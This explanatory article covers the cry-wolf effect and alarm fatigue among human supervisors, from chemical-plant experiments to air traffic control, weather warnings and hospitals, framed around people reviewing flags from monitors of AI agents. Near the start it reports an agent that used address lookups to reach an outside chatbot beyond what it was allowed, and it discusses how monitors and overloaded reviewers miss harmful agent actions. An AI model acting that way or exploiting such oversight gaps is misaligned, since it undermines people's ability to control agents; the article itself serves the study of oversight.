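# How human supervisors respond to automated alerts under time pressure and repeated false alarms

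## Alerts, false alarms and the supervisor's decision

An alert, or alarm, is a signal from an automated system that something may need a person's attention. The person who must decide what to do about it is the supervisor, or reviewer. Nurses, pilots, control-room operators and baggage screeners all do this job, and more recently so do people in software companies who supervise AI agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a large language model inside a program that lets it plan a step, act with software tools, observe the outcome and repeat. Alerting systems also go off when nothing is wrong, and psychologists and engineers have studied how these false alarms affect supervisors since the 1980s.

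For example, a monitoring program at such a company flags a coding agent for contacting an address outside the company's network. The agent may have needed a software package for its task, or it may be doing something that nobody allowed. The reviewer has never seen the task before, and the session record runs to hundreds of lines. Two colleagues are waiting for answers on other matters, more flags are in the queue, and the agent keeps working while the reviewer reads.

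Something close to this happened at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which disclosed in September 2026 that an agent had used the internet's address-lookup system to reach an outside chatbot. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes after that, and the run ended 2.5 hours later. The paper also reports that monitors at Anthropic, another AI developer, flag about 100,000 transcripts (records of agents' sessions) in a week. Other AI programs filter and summarise those flags, and people read about 50 of the transcripts.

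### The four outcomes

In any one case the monitor either raises an alert or stays silent, and something either is wrong or is not. An alert when something is wrong is a hit; silence when something is wrong is a miss. An alert when nothing is wrong is a false alarm, and silence when nothing is wrong is a correct silence. Five quantities follow from counting these:

- Hit rate = hits ÷ (hits + misses)
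- False-alarm rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct silences)
- Base rate = (hits + misses) ÷ all cases
- Positive predictive value (PPV) = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms)
- Negative predictive value (NPV) = correct silences ÷ (correct silences + misses)

The false-alarm rate is easy to confuse with the PPV, which is the share of alerts that are real. A false-alarm rate of 1% means that the system raises an alert in one of every hundred harmless cases, not that 1% of its alerts are false. Supervisors experience the PPV directly in their daily work. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, assume that people can form a roughly accurate picture of PPV and NPV from working with an alarm system, but not of the underlying hit rate and false-alarm rate.

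A monitor that looks good on paper can still produce mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The reviewer receives about 109 alerts, of which 9 are real and about 100 are false alarms. If 100 of the 10,000 actions were harmful, the same monitor would produce about 189 alerts, and 90 of them would be real.

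| | 10 harmful actions | 100 harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 9 | 90 |
| Misses | 1 | 10 |
| False alarms | about 100 | 99 |
| Correct silences | about 9,890 | 9,801 |
| All alerts | about 109 | 189 |
| PPV | about 8% | about 48% |
| NPV | 99.99% | 99.9% |

The same monitor is wrong eleven times out of twelve in one workplace and about half the time in the other. The reason is easiest to see in terms of odds:

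real alerts : false alarms = (harmful : harmless actions) × (hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

For this monitor the last term is 0.90 ÷ 0.01, or 90, so an alert multiplies the odds of harm by 90. But when the odds start at 10 to 9,990, an alert raises them to only about 9 to 100. Half of the alerts would be real if the base rate were about 1.1%.

Improving the monitor's hit rate would help the reviewer much less than cutting its false-alarm rate. With 10 harmful actions, raising the hit rate from 90% to 100% increases the PPV from about 8% to about 9%. To make half of the alerts real, the engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.09%, an elevenfold reduction.

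Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) showed analytically in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that most warnings from a sensitive collision alarm can be false even when its false-alarm rate is low, because collisions are rare. The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's monitors, which flag one or two transcripts in every thousand. Their false-alarm rate therefore cannot be much above 0.2%, far better than the 1% in the example. But if only one transcript in 100,000 were harmful, a monitor with a 90% hit rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate would still be right in fewer than one flag out of a hundred. The true base rate is hard to establish because harmful transcripts that no monitor flags and no person reads are not counted.

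For the same reason, a monitor can look better in tests than it does in use. Testers often build a set in which about half of the cases are harmful, and the PPV (called precision in machine learning) on such a set is a poor guide to the PPV in a service where one message in a hundred is harmful. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial service that screens text for harm, therefore calculates precision for base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. It uses the pessimistic end of the uncertainty range for both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. This matters because a detector with no false alarms in a small test has an apparent precision of 100% at every base rate, even though its true false-alarm rate could be 1%.

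Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, directly measured the share of false alarms from monitors of AI agents. Across four combinations of monitor and benchmark, with 510 alarms in all, between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms fell on safe runs. Benchmark designers choose how many unsafe runs to include. If harmful runs are rarer in ordinary use, as they presumably are, the share of false alarms will be higher there.

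### Why designers accept false alarms

Most monitors produce a score, and the designer picks a threshold above which the score triggers an alert. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful cases but also flags more harmless ones. Yan and colleagues found true and false alarms mixed throughout the monitors' score rankings, so no threshold separated them cleanly.

Designers usually weigh the harm of a missed event against that of a false alarm. A missed act of sabotage or a missed collision may be a disaster, whereas a false alarm takes up a few minutes of someone's time. Suppose that a lower threshold lets the monitor in the example catch all 10 harmful actions but raises its false-alarm rate to 5%. The reviewer now gets about 510 alerts instead of 109, and the PPV falls to about 2%. The monitor catches one more harmful action but produces about 400 more alerts, a trade that looks sound if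 the harm averted outweighs 400 interruptions.

*Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, Jones's master's thesis on collision warnings for cars, describes a trade-off in which an earlier warning gives the driver more time to avoid the hazard but is also more likely to be unnecessary. A warning can be unnecessary because the sensor was wrong or because a real hazard has since gone away. The second kind of alert is non-actionable, meaning that it may be technically correct but calls for no action. The difference between a non-actionable alert and a false alarm may not matter much to the person who has to deal with it.

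The weak point in the cost argument is its assumption that the supervisor treats the five-hundredth alert like the first. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information*, remark that designers do not always realise that many false alarms can lead the operator to ignore the system. They cite Sorkin and Woods (1985), who found that person and machine together may outperform the person alone only when the false-alarm rate is fairly low. The problem is worse when hazards are rare, because keeping misses down then produces even more false alarms.

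*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) includes the human reviewer's limits in its evaluation of guards that decide which AI agent actions go to a person. It tests a range of thresholds on 125 hand-labelled actions, most of them chosen to be hard. Candidate settings include the one with the lowest total error, with each kind of error weighted, and the one with the fewest false alarms among those that let no dangerous action through. The study then adds a simulated reviewer who is reliable up to a fixed number of reviews and less reliable after that, so a dangerous action can slip through even after the guard has sent it to a person. Because the reviewer is simulated, the result depends on an assumption about how fast people tire, which only studies of people can test.

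A monitor's hit rate is the largest share of harmful actions that the monitor and its reviewer can stop together. In the example, the monitor catches 90% of harmful actions, but if the reviewer handles only 80% of the real alerts correctly, together they stop 72%. Companies have begun to test the hit rates of monitors for AI agents by having outside testers plant known faults to see what the monitors miss. Pistillo and colleagues found no comparable published test of the human reviewers.

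### Act, ignore or cross-check

Manzey and colleagues distinguish three responses to an alert. The supervisor can act on it at once, ignore it, or cross-check it against other evidence before responding. Cross-checking is not always possible. With a remote smoke detector or a warning of ice in flight, to use their examples, the supervisor has no other evidence to check. The reviewer of the AI agent, however, can cross-check an alert by reading the transcript.

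Without a cross-check, the rational choice depends on the PPV and on what each mistake costs. In the example, about 11 alerts are false for every real one. If stopping a harmless run costs one unit, stopping every flagged run is worthwhile as long as letting a harmful one continue costs more than 11 units. Below that, the reviewer should ignore them all. Either way the calculation prescribes the same response to every alert, because with nothing else to go on the alerts all look alike. (What people really do at different levels of PPV is a matter for experiment.)

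Suppose a check is a tenth as bad as a needless stop and always gives the right answer. Checking all 109 alerts is then about as bad as 11 needless stops, while stopping every flagged run would cause about 100. Real checks are less attractive than this because they take time from other work, the agent may do further damage while the reviewer reads, and no check is always right. Manzey and colleagues accordingly describe the decision as having two stages. People first judge whether the system's alerts are so likely to be right, or so likely to be wrong, that checking is not worth the effort. They check only if neither is true.

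An alerting system also affects what people do while it is silent. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Meyer distinguished compliance, which is acting when the system raises an alert, from reliance, which is staying passive when it does not. Meyer gives the example of a cockpit warning of ice in the carburettor, which can make the engine fail. A pilot complies by acting against the ice when the warning comes on, and relies on the warning by taking no precautions because it is off, which the pilot may do without having thought about it.

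In principle, compliance with alerts should follow the PPV, and reliance on the monitor's silence should follow the NPV. But a high NPV can come mostly from a low base rate of harm. In the example the NPV is 99.99%, but 99.9% of the actions would have been harmless with no monitor at all. The monitor still provides a real gain, cutting the harmful share of the actions nobody looks at from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,900.

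Studies disagree on whether false alarms reduce only compliance (acting on alerts) or also reliance (assuming all is well when there is no alert). *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* reports an experiment in which the false-alarm rate affected only compliance and the miss rate affected only reliance. Manzey and colleagues list earlier studies that agree, and others in which false alarms lowered both. If false alarms reduce only compliance, supervisors will fail to act on some real alerts. If they also reduce reliance, supervisors will start to check cases without alerts as well, which takes effort they may not be able to spare but could turn up some of the problems the monitor missed.

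### Answering alerts and approving requests

In much supervision of AI agents, no monitor picks out the suspicious cases, and a person approves every output or request. Reid and colleagues note that the software around an agent can include approval checkpoints. A coding agent, for example, may have to ask before each command it runs, as it did for the paid testers in an August 2026 Anthropic study described by the programmer Willison. One can treat such a checkpoint as an alerting system that goes off every time, so its hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 100% and its PPV equals the base rate. In the example, the person would face 10,000 requests, of which 10 deserve a refusal.

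Alerts and approval requests also differ in what happens when the supervisor does nothing. An agent that has triggered an alert usually carries on until somebody stops it, so harm can continue if the reviewer is slow or absent. An agent that needs approval waits, so a slow reviewer holds up the work. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic has reported that its agents spend about 80% of their sessions idle, waiting for human input. Supervisors are under pressure to dismiss alerts and to approve requests, and both responses let the agent proceed.

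Designers can have an automated guard allow plainly safe requests, block plainly dangerous ones and send only the doubtful ones to a person. This still requires a threshold, with its false alarms and misses. After studying how people oversee agents in practice, Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that effective oversight will need new kinds of monitoring after release and new ways for people and AI systems to manage autonomy and risk together.

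How well a supervisor decides whether to act on an alert, ignore it or check it depends on the conditions of the work. Most of the earlier alerts may have been false, or there may be too many to examine carefully. The same request may have come up so often that the supervisor approves it without reading it. The system may have been right for so long that checking it seems a waste of time. The decision may be due in seconds or minutes, and in policing or on a flight deck the supervisor may also be under threat.

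## Why people ignore alarms that are usually false

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to respond to alarms more slowly, or not at all, after many of them have proved false. The name comes from Aesop's fable and entered psychology with *Cry Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms* (1984), a book by the stress researcher Shlomo Breznitz. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes Breznitz's experiments, in which the experimenter threatened people with a painful shock and then called it off. Each cancelled threat made the warnings less credible.

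A supervisor who has seen nine in ten alarms turn out to be false has good reason to expect the next one to be false too, and may be right to ignore it, even though it could be real. Ignoring alarms is a mistake if the chance that they are real and the harm from missing a real one justify the time spent responding, or if an easy check would have shown which ones were real. It is also a mistake to keep ignoring them after engineers have fixed the system.

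### Responses follow the odds

Experimenters first asked whether people's responses change with the PPV, the share of alerts that are real. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) gave participants a background tracking task while warnings came in, with bonuses and penalties that rewarded both accurate tracking and fast responses to the warnings. Participants responded quickly when the PPV was high and mostly slowly when it was low. In between, the response times fell into two clusters, one fast and one slow. According to Manzey and colleagues, quick responses still predominated at a PPV of 0.39, and the shift to slow ones came at 0.25, the lowest value tested.

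People who responded slowly to unreliable warnings were protecting their tracking score, which they were paid to do. Getty and colleagues judged such strategies "essentially optimal" for the bonuses and penalties on offer.

In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, a 1993 doctoral dissertation by Bliss, 138 students worked on other tasks while alarms sounded, 25%, 50% or 75% of which were true. About 90% of the students answered roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be true, a pattern called probability matching. The other 10% or so used an all-or-nothing strategy. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton reported the same split in a 1995 article. The urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task had only modest effects on how often people responded.

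Probability matching looks like a fair compromise, but it wastes effort when the person cannot tell a true alarm from a false one. Suppose someone answers a share *r* of the alarms, picked without any information about which are real. Then:

share of correct decisions = *r* × PPV + (1 − *r*) × (1 − PPV)

When only 25% of alarms are real (a PPV of 25%), a person who responds to a quarter of them at random is right 62.5% of the time, while a person who ignores every alarm is right 75% of the time. The first person does catch some real alarms, but only a quarter of them.

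### When nobody can check the alarm

The early experiments tested no PPV below 0.25, and alarms in the field often have a lower one. Manzey and colleagues covered the range from 0.1 to 0.9 in four experiments with 256 students. Each student ran a simulated control room in a chemical plant, ordering chemicals, which took some mental arithmetic, and checking product quality. About six containers a minute passed a checkpoint, each staying for five seconds, and an alarm system showed a green light for a good product and a red light for a bad one. The student could send a container back for rework or let it pass.

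In every condition, the alarm system caught 80% of the bad containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the good ones. Only the proportion of bad containers differed, from 5% in one group to 81% in another, which raised the share of alarms that were correct (the PPV) from 0.1 to 0.9. The students practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after each wrong decision, and then saw a table of the system's true hits and errors. Unlike most people who work with alarms, they knew the odds. A correct decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, whether the student passed a bad container or rejected a good one. Each correct order earned 1.5 points.

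In the first experiment, the 56 participants had no way to check whether an alarm was true. By the second block of 100 containers, participants whose alarms had a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.1, meaning one alarm in ten was true, answered about 16% of them on average. Those whose alarms had a PPV of 0.7 or 0.9 answered nearly all of them. The response rate rose sharply between PPVs of 0.5 and 0.7.

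Individuals responded very differently, although their average response rates look like probability matching. Of the 35 people whose alarms had a PPV of 0.5 or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them. Another 16 answered some and ignored others, usually answering more than probability matching would predict, such as 66% of alarms at a PPV of 0.5. The remaining three answered virtually every alarm, including one person for whom 90% were false. Manzey and colleagues suspect that the people with a mixed strategy were reluctant to do nothing when an alarm went off, and hoped to catch some of the real problems by chance.

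### When ignoring is rational

By the scoring of this experiment, the 16 who ignored nearly everything had chosen well. The weighing of odds against costs described earlier comes down to a threshold: a person who cannot check should answer an alarm only if

PPV > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

In the experiment, ignoring a true alarm and responding to a false one carried equal penalties, so responding was the better policy on the alarm task only when the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that were true, was above 0.5. At a PPV of 0.1, ignoring every alarm was the right decision nine times in ten. At exactly 0.5, ignoring every alarm and responding to every alarm did equally well on the alarm task, but ignoring them left more time for ordering chemicals. People in the low-PPV groups did complete more orders than those in the high-PPV groups.

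The argument depends on the premise that a miss costs no more than a false alarm, and in dangerous work that is rarely true. The threshold falls quickly as misses become more expensive:

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Answer every alarm if the PPV is above |
|---|---|
| The same | 50% |
| 4 times | 20% |
| 10 times | about 9% |
| 100 times | about 1% |

If a bad container had cost ten times as much as a needless rework, everyone with a PPV of 0.1 should have answered every alarm. Manzey and colleagues accept this, writing that ignoring alarms can be rational but not from the point of view of safety. Where a miss is far worse than a false alarm and no check is possible, they advise employers to require a response to every alarm rather than leave the decision to the individual. Airline pilots are already required to respond to every cockpit warning of an impending mid-air collision.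 Where the PPV is above 0.5 and no check is possible, Manzey and colleagues see little need for a person, since people answer nearly every alarm anyway and a machine could do the same.

The rule also leaves out who bears the consequences of each error. A needless response takes the supervisor's time now, whereas a miss only occasionally does harm, and mostly to somebody else. A supervisor who weighs only the consequences to themselves will set a higher threshold for responding than the employer or the public would want. The experiment could not test this because one person collected all the points. It may also have made responding seem too easy, since an answer took a couple of clicks and responding to an alarm on the job often takes real work.

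### What a cross-check changes

In the second experiment, 80 new participants could check any container before deciding. Checks were always accurate but took about eight seconds, during which participants could not order chemicals. Manzey and colleagues expected people to check most when they were least certain, at a PPV of 0.5, and to ignore alarms at 0.1 as before.

Participants checked most alarms at every positive predictive value (PPV, the share of alarms that are real) from 0.1 to 0.7. Nobody ignored 90% of them. In the two groups with the least reliable alarms, only two people ignored more than half in the second block, even though most of their checks had found nothing wrong. People ignored fewer alarms with practice. Oddly, decisions about alarms were most accurate where the alarms were least reliable, with 98% correct at a PPV of 0.1 and 82% at 0.7, where people more often acted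 without checking.

Participants treated the two kinds of error differently, although the scoring weighted them equally. When 90% of alarms were correct (a PPV of 0.9), many accepted a 10% risk of reworking a good container, but when only 10% were correct, they went to considerable trouble to avoid a 10% risk of passing a bad one. The chemical plant story may have made misses feel more serious than the points implied. Or people may find it easier to forgive an error that comes from following a machine than one that comes from disregarding it.

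The paper calls this behaviour "over-checking", and the points people could earn give a rough test of that label. At a PPV of 0.1, a block of 100 containers produced about 42 red lights, and checking all of them would have earned about 17 points more than ignoring them all. People whose alarms had a PPV of 0.5 or less completed about 14 fewer orders per block than their counterparts in the first experiment, a loss of about 21 points. So at 0.1, checking probably lost slightly more points than it gained. At 0.5, where ignoring every alarm would have earned nothing, the same effort earned over 100 points and was clearly worthwhile.

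The third and fourth experiments made checking harder in different ways.

| Experiment | Participants | Cross-check | Most common response at PPV 0.1 | Most common response at PPV 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | Impossible | Ignore | Act |
| 2 | 80 | About 8 seconds | Check | Act |
| 3 | 60 | About 14 seconds | Check | Act |
| 4 | 60 | Possible, with a third task to do | Ignore | Act |

Nearly doubling the time needed to check an alarm made people check somewhat less overall, and three of the 60 participants ignored more than 80% of alarms, but the pattern of responses stayed the same. Adding a third task, in which participants had to open and close valves in the right order, changed the pattern. At a PPV of 0.1, people ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 in that group ignored more than 90%. At a PPV of 0.7, they acted on most alarms without checking. Checking remained the most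 common response only at 0.3 and 0.5. This result agrees with Bliss and Dunn's 2000 finding that a heavier workload strengthens the cry-wolf effect when many alarms are false.

People therefore seem to ignore alarms less because they distrust the system than because they have other things to do. They checked alarms carefully when they had time and neglected them when they did not, even though the alarms and the odds were the same. A company that gives its reviewers a way to check alerts, but too much other work to use it, should expect the cry-wolf effect to return.

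It is unclear how far these results apply to people who review AI agents, because nobody in the experiments supervised one. Reading the record of an agent's session takes much longer than eight or 14 seconds and may still leave the reviewer unsure. Manzey and colleagues leave open how much uncertainty a check must remove before people will bother to do it.

Raising the alarm's threshold would reduce false alarms but cause more misses, and these experiments suggest that misses make people trust green lights less. In the second experiment, when the share of green lights that were correct fell from 98% to 93%, the share that people stopped to check rose from zero to about 40%. False alarms had no visible effect on how far people trusted the green lights. Wickens and Colcombe's cockpit study, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, reached a compatible conclusion. A system with four false alarms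 for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on the pilots' other task, while systems prone to misses appeared to be harmful.

### Air traffic controllers

Outside the laboratory, air traffic control provides some of the best evidence, because radar and radio recordings show what controllers did and when. A conflict alert warns a controller that two aircraft are on course to come too close to each other. Controllers can check it on the radar screen they are already watching.

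*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) examined 607 conflict alerts and 178 low-altitude warnings from 22 American facilities. The Federal Aviation Administration requested the study after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly to alerts. Controllers handling aircraft between airports made no response to 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings. Controllers handling traffic near airports made no response to 44% of conflict alerts and 61% of low-altitude warnings.

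The recordings suggest that those numbers mostly reflect alerts that needed no new action, rather than a severe cry-wolf effect. No alert in the sample led to an operational error, the agency's term for aircraft coming closer than the rules allow. When controllers responded to a conflict, they did so before the alert in 67% of cases. Between airports, 31% of conflict alerts lasted 12 seconds or less, too short for any instruction to have taken effect. About half of the aircraft involved in these alerts were on military, training or similar flights, many with arrangements made in advance. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts were a nuisance, meaning they were valid by the system's rules but of no use to the controller.

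This evidence is limited because the sample contains no failures. It shows that controllers were right to leave these alerts unanswered, but not what they would do about a real conflict they had overlooked, which is the case the alert exists for. The same report describes an accident investigation that found a low-altitude warning speaker muted with paper and masking tape, so someone at that facility had evidently stopped judging each warning individually.

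Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, looked for the cry-wolf effect more directly by separating true alerts from false ones. They analysed the aircraft tracks around 495 conflict alerts, of which 45% were false, with rates from 28% to 58% across centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no sign that these controllers neglected true alerts or answered them late. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. The conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), adds that aircraft came too close to each other no more often where false alerts were more common.

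The second chemical-plant experiment suggests that people who can check every alert at a glance would behave this way. The result is weaker evidence about less reliable alarms, because the PPVs in this study ran from about 0.42 to 0.72, and Getty's participants still responded quickly at 0.39. The study also found an exception to the reassuring pattern. When a conflict was hard to visualise, and so among the hardest to check, controllers depended more on the alerting system to tell them about it but complied less with its alerts.

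### Weather and disaster warnings

Unlike controllers, members of the public receive few warnings, rarely learn how often the warnings are right, and may be unable to check one until it is too late to act. Nautilus reports that about three-quarters of the US National Weather Service's tornado warnings are false.

In a 2009 article, Simmons and Sutter linked high regional rates of false tornado warnings to more deaths and injuries. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) concludes that warnings for hazards with many false alarms become less effective over time at prompting people to prepare. But a 2015 review by Trainor and colleagues found little sign of a cry-wolf effect in much of the research on hurricanes, tornadoes and floods. Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the south-eastern United States in 2019. Respondents were very bad at estimating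 how often warnings were false, and those in areas with many false alarms still took shelter at some of the highest rates.

The survey suggests that the disagreement arises partly because people who do not know how often warnings are false cannot closely adjust their behaviour to that rate. Another reason is that regions differ in many ways at once. An area with many false tornado warnings probably has many tornadoes too, which may lead its residents to take warnings seriously. Comparisons between regions cannot easily separate the two influences.

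Carnation, a town of about 2,000 people in Washington State, lies below a dam. In July 2020 its siren sounded by mistake, with a message that the dam had failed, and residents tried to flee along blocked roads. Seven more false alarms followed in under four years. According to Nautilus, the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time the siren went off and found that nobody else was coming. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, though she thought waiting was probably the wrong decision. Waiting would let her cross-check the alarm, but residents had an hour at most to escape, and she would use up some of that time. The director of the town's senior centre, however, said the false alarms had left the centre better prepared.

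Experiments can vary the number of false alarms while holding the risk constant. In LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015), participants were given a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid, and decided whether to salt a town's roads against ice. More false alarms made them less willing to take precautions. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports 354 participants and describes the effect as significant but moderate.

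Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel ran a larger online test with 2,000 people in the United Kingdom (*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, 2023). In each of ten simulated seasons, participants had 500 points, which extreme weather would wipe out, and said how much they would pay for protection. Before deciding, they saw a forecast of the probability of extreme weather, with a warning if it was 60% or more. One group received accurate forecasts, and about 75% of its warnings came true. A second received forecasts that overstated the risk in many seasons, and only about 42% of its warnings came true. A third received forecasts that missed many extreme seasons. In the tenth season, all three groups received accurate forecasts.

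Among people who received a warning in that last season, those with a history of false alarms offered 305 points on average for protection, and those with accurate forecasts offered 330. This cry-wolf effect is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and smaller than the warnings' record would have justified. Protection against a 75% chance of losing 500 points is worth about 375 points to someone who is neutral about risk, and protection against a 42% chance is worth about 210. A person who went only by past warnings would have offered over 150 points less after false alarms, but the participants offered 25 less. When there was no warning, both groups offered 170 points.

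Some evidence suggests that people keep distrusting warnings after the false alarms stop. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues found that false alarms in the first three seasons lowered the final offer about as much as those in the last three, and concluded that people do not regain lost trust in a warning. But the analysis was exploratory, and nobody had told the participants that the forecasts had become accurate, so they had little reason to discount the earlier false alarms.

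### Alarms that state how likely the danger is

An ordinary alarm is either on or off, so it gives the same signal for a near-certain emergency as for an unlikely one. A graded alarm, also called a likelihood alarm, gives different signals for the two. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed such displays in 1988. Manzey and colleagues recommend them where people cannot check an alarm in any other way, citing a 2014 study in which graded alarms significantly improved decisions.

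Suppose that 10 of 100 alarms are real and that a miss does four times as much harm as a false alarm. The threshold from the earlier table is then 20%, so a person who cannot check the alarms should ignore all 100, and will miss the 10 real ones. Now suppose the system labels 20 of the alarms "likely" and 80 "possible", and that 8 of the real ones are among the 20. The likely alarms are worth answering because their PPV is 40%, while the possible ones, with a PPV of 2.5%, fall below the threshold. Answering only the likely alarms catches 8 of the 10 real problems and means responding to 12 false alarms, which halves the total harm from errors compared with ignoring every alarm.

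Grading alarms makes the two real problems among the "possible" alarms easier to ignore, because people take the label to mean that ignoring them is reasonable. It shifts responses to the alarms where they are most useful, but doesn't increase responses to every alarm.

The weather experiments tested whether people use stated probabilities after a run of false alarms. According to Hembach-Stunden and colleagues, earlier work by LeClerc and Joslyn found that errors damage trust and compliance less when forecasts include probabilities. Every forecast in the Hembach-Stunden experiment included one. People with a history of false alarms raised their offers as steeply with the stated probability as people with accurate forecasts, but from a lower starting point. The stated probability affected offers considerably more than the history of false alarms did. Including probabilities therefore kept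 people sensitive to the risk but did not remove the cry-wolf effect. The false-alarm group responded this way even though its earlier forecasts had often given probabilities of 60% to 85% when the real risk was 15% to 40%.

Allendoerfer and colleagues also recommended graded alerts for air traffic control, but based the grades on urgency, with the display becoming more conspicuous as a conflict came closer. A system that combined urgency and likelihood in one scale could make an unlikely conflict look probable just because little time was left. In their cockpit study, Wickens and Colcombe did not go as far as recommending alerts graded by likelihood, and called for more research on their benefits.

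Grading alarms can help only if the system's scores at least partly separate true alarms from false ones. The scores from the monitors that Yan and colleagues tested did not, so labels based on them would put both kinds in the same group and help the reviewer no more than a plain alert.

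## What a high volume of alarms does to the people who answer them

The cry-wolf effect depends on the share of alarms that are false, while alarm fatigue is thought to depend on how many alarms there are. If only the share of false alarms mattered, two reviewers whose alerts were right equally often would treat each alert alike, even if one got ten a day and the other five hundred. If alarm fatigue also occurs, the reviewer with five hundred should answer more slowly and miss more.

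Most of the evidence comes from hospitals, where bedside monitors sound when a patient's heart rate, breathing or blood oxygen crosses a limit. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, reported 98 alarm-related injuries to patients between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of them fatal (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*). In one case reported in the press in 2010, a monitor gave repeated low-heart-rate alarms before a patient's heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Government investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

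Researchers define alarm fatigue differently. Zhu and colleagues define it as longer response times and lower response rates among hospital staff. On that definition, every slow response counts as alarm fatigue, whatever caused it, so the term cannot explain why the response was slow. Others use the term for a mental state in which staff have become desensitised to alarms. According to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, researchers do not agree on how to measure alarm fatigue, and evidence is lacking on how closely it follows the number of alarms.

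### Four reasons for a slow response

A nurse who does not respond to a monitor alarm may expect it to be false, no longer notice it, be busy with another patient, or be exhausted. These causes look the same in a log of response times but call for different remedies.

| Explanation | What makes responses worse | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Mistrust | A low PPV, even when alarms are few | Fewer false alarms |
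| Tuning out | Long exposure to the same sounds | Rarer or more distinct sounds |
| Lack of time | More alarms and other tasks than the hours allow | Fewer alarms of any kind, or more staff |
| Tiredness | Long shifts and lost sleep | Rest |

Alarm volume itself causes only tuning out and lack of time. In hospitals, these two effects and mistrust are hard to separate because a busy shift tends to bring more patients, more alarms, more false alarms and more tired staff at once. The chemical-plant experiments by Manzey and colleagues separated mistrust from lack of time by adding a third task while the alarms and the odds that an alarm was true stayed the same.

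Zhu and colleagues interviewed 27 intensive care nurses in south-west China, who differed on how experience affected their response to alarms. One said that after a long time on the unit you still hear the alarms but are less alert to them. Another had seen colleagues switch off blood-pressure monitoring so that it could not sound, and a third described skipping steps at night when an infusion pump ran dry. But several said that experience had made them more sensitive to alarms, because they had learned to tell from the tone and colour which ones were urgent. New nurses sometimes failed to notice an alarm right beside them, so long exposure cannot be the only cause of inattention.

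In *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 nurses and five nurse managers in Beijing. They identified many possible causes of alarm fatigue, including alarms that sound alike, crowded wards, poor training and differences in how responsible people feel. Such interviews are useful for finding possible causes, but they can't show how much each one matters.

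### How many alarms there are

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) counts every monitor alarm over 31 days in a San Francisco hospital's 77 adult intensive care beds, which were used by 461 patients. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms, most of them silent text messages. Audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. A nurse with two patients would hear one about every four minutes from those patients alone.

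Four nurse scientists then compared 12,671 alarms for dangerous heart rhythms with the patients' other signals, such as the blood-pressure trace, and judged 88.8% of them false. Many of the true alarms needed no action either. Of 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be fatal, 93% were for episodes too short to warrant treatment. Drew and colleagues did not measure how nurses responded to the alarms.

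Emergency departments can also have a high volume of alarms. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, counted 396,011 alarms over two months in three Swedish departments. There were 17 or 18 alarms per nurse per hour at the two busier sites and 10 at the rural one. About 85% were technical alarms, typically caused by a loose sensor.

### What cameras recorded

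Bonafide, Lin and colleagues studied whether frequent alarms slow nurses down by filming 36 nurses for 210 hours in patients' rooms at a children's hospital in Philadelphia (*Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*). They recorded 5,070 alarms. Among the alarms about a patient's condition, 87% in intensive care and 99% on the general ward required no action.

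For each potentially critical alarm that sounded while no clinician was in the room, the researchers timed how long the nurse took to enter or look in through a window or door. They compared that time with the number of non-actionable alarms the same patient had produced in the previous two hours.

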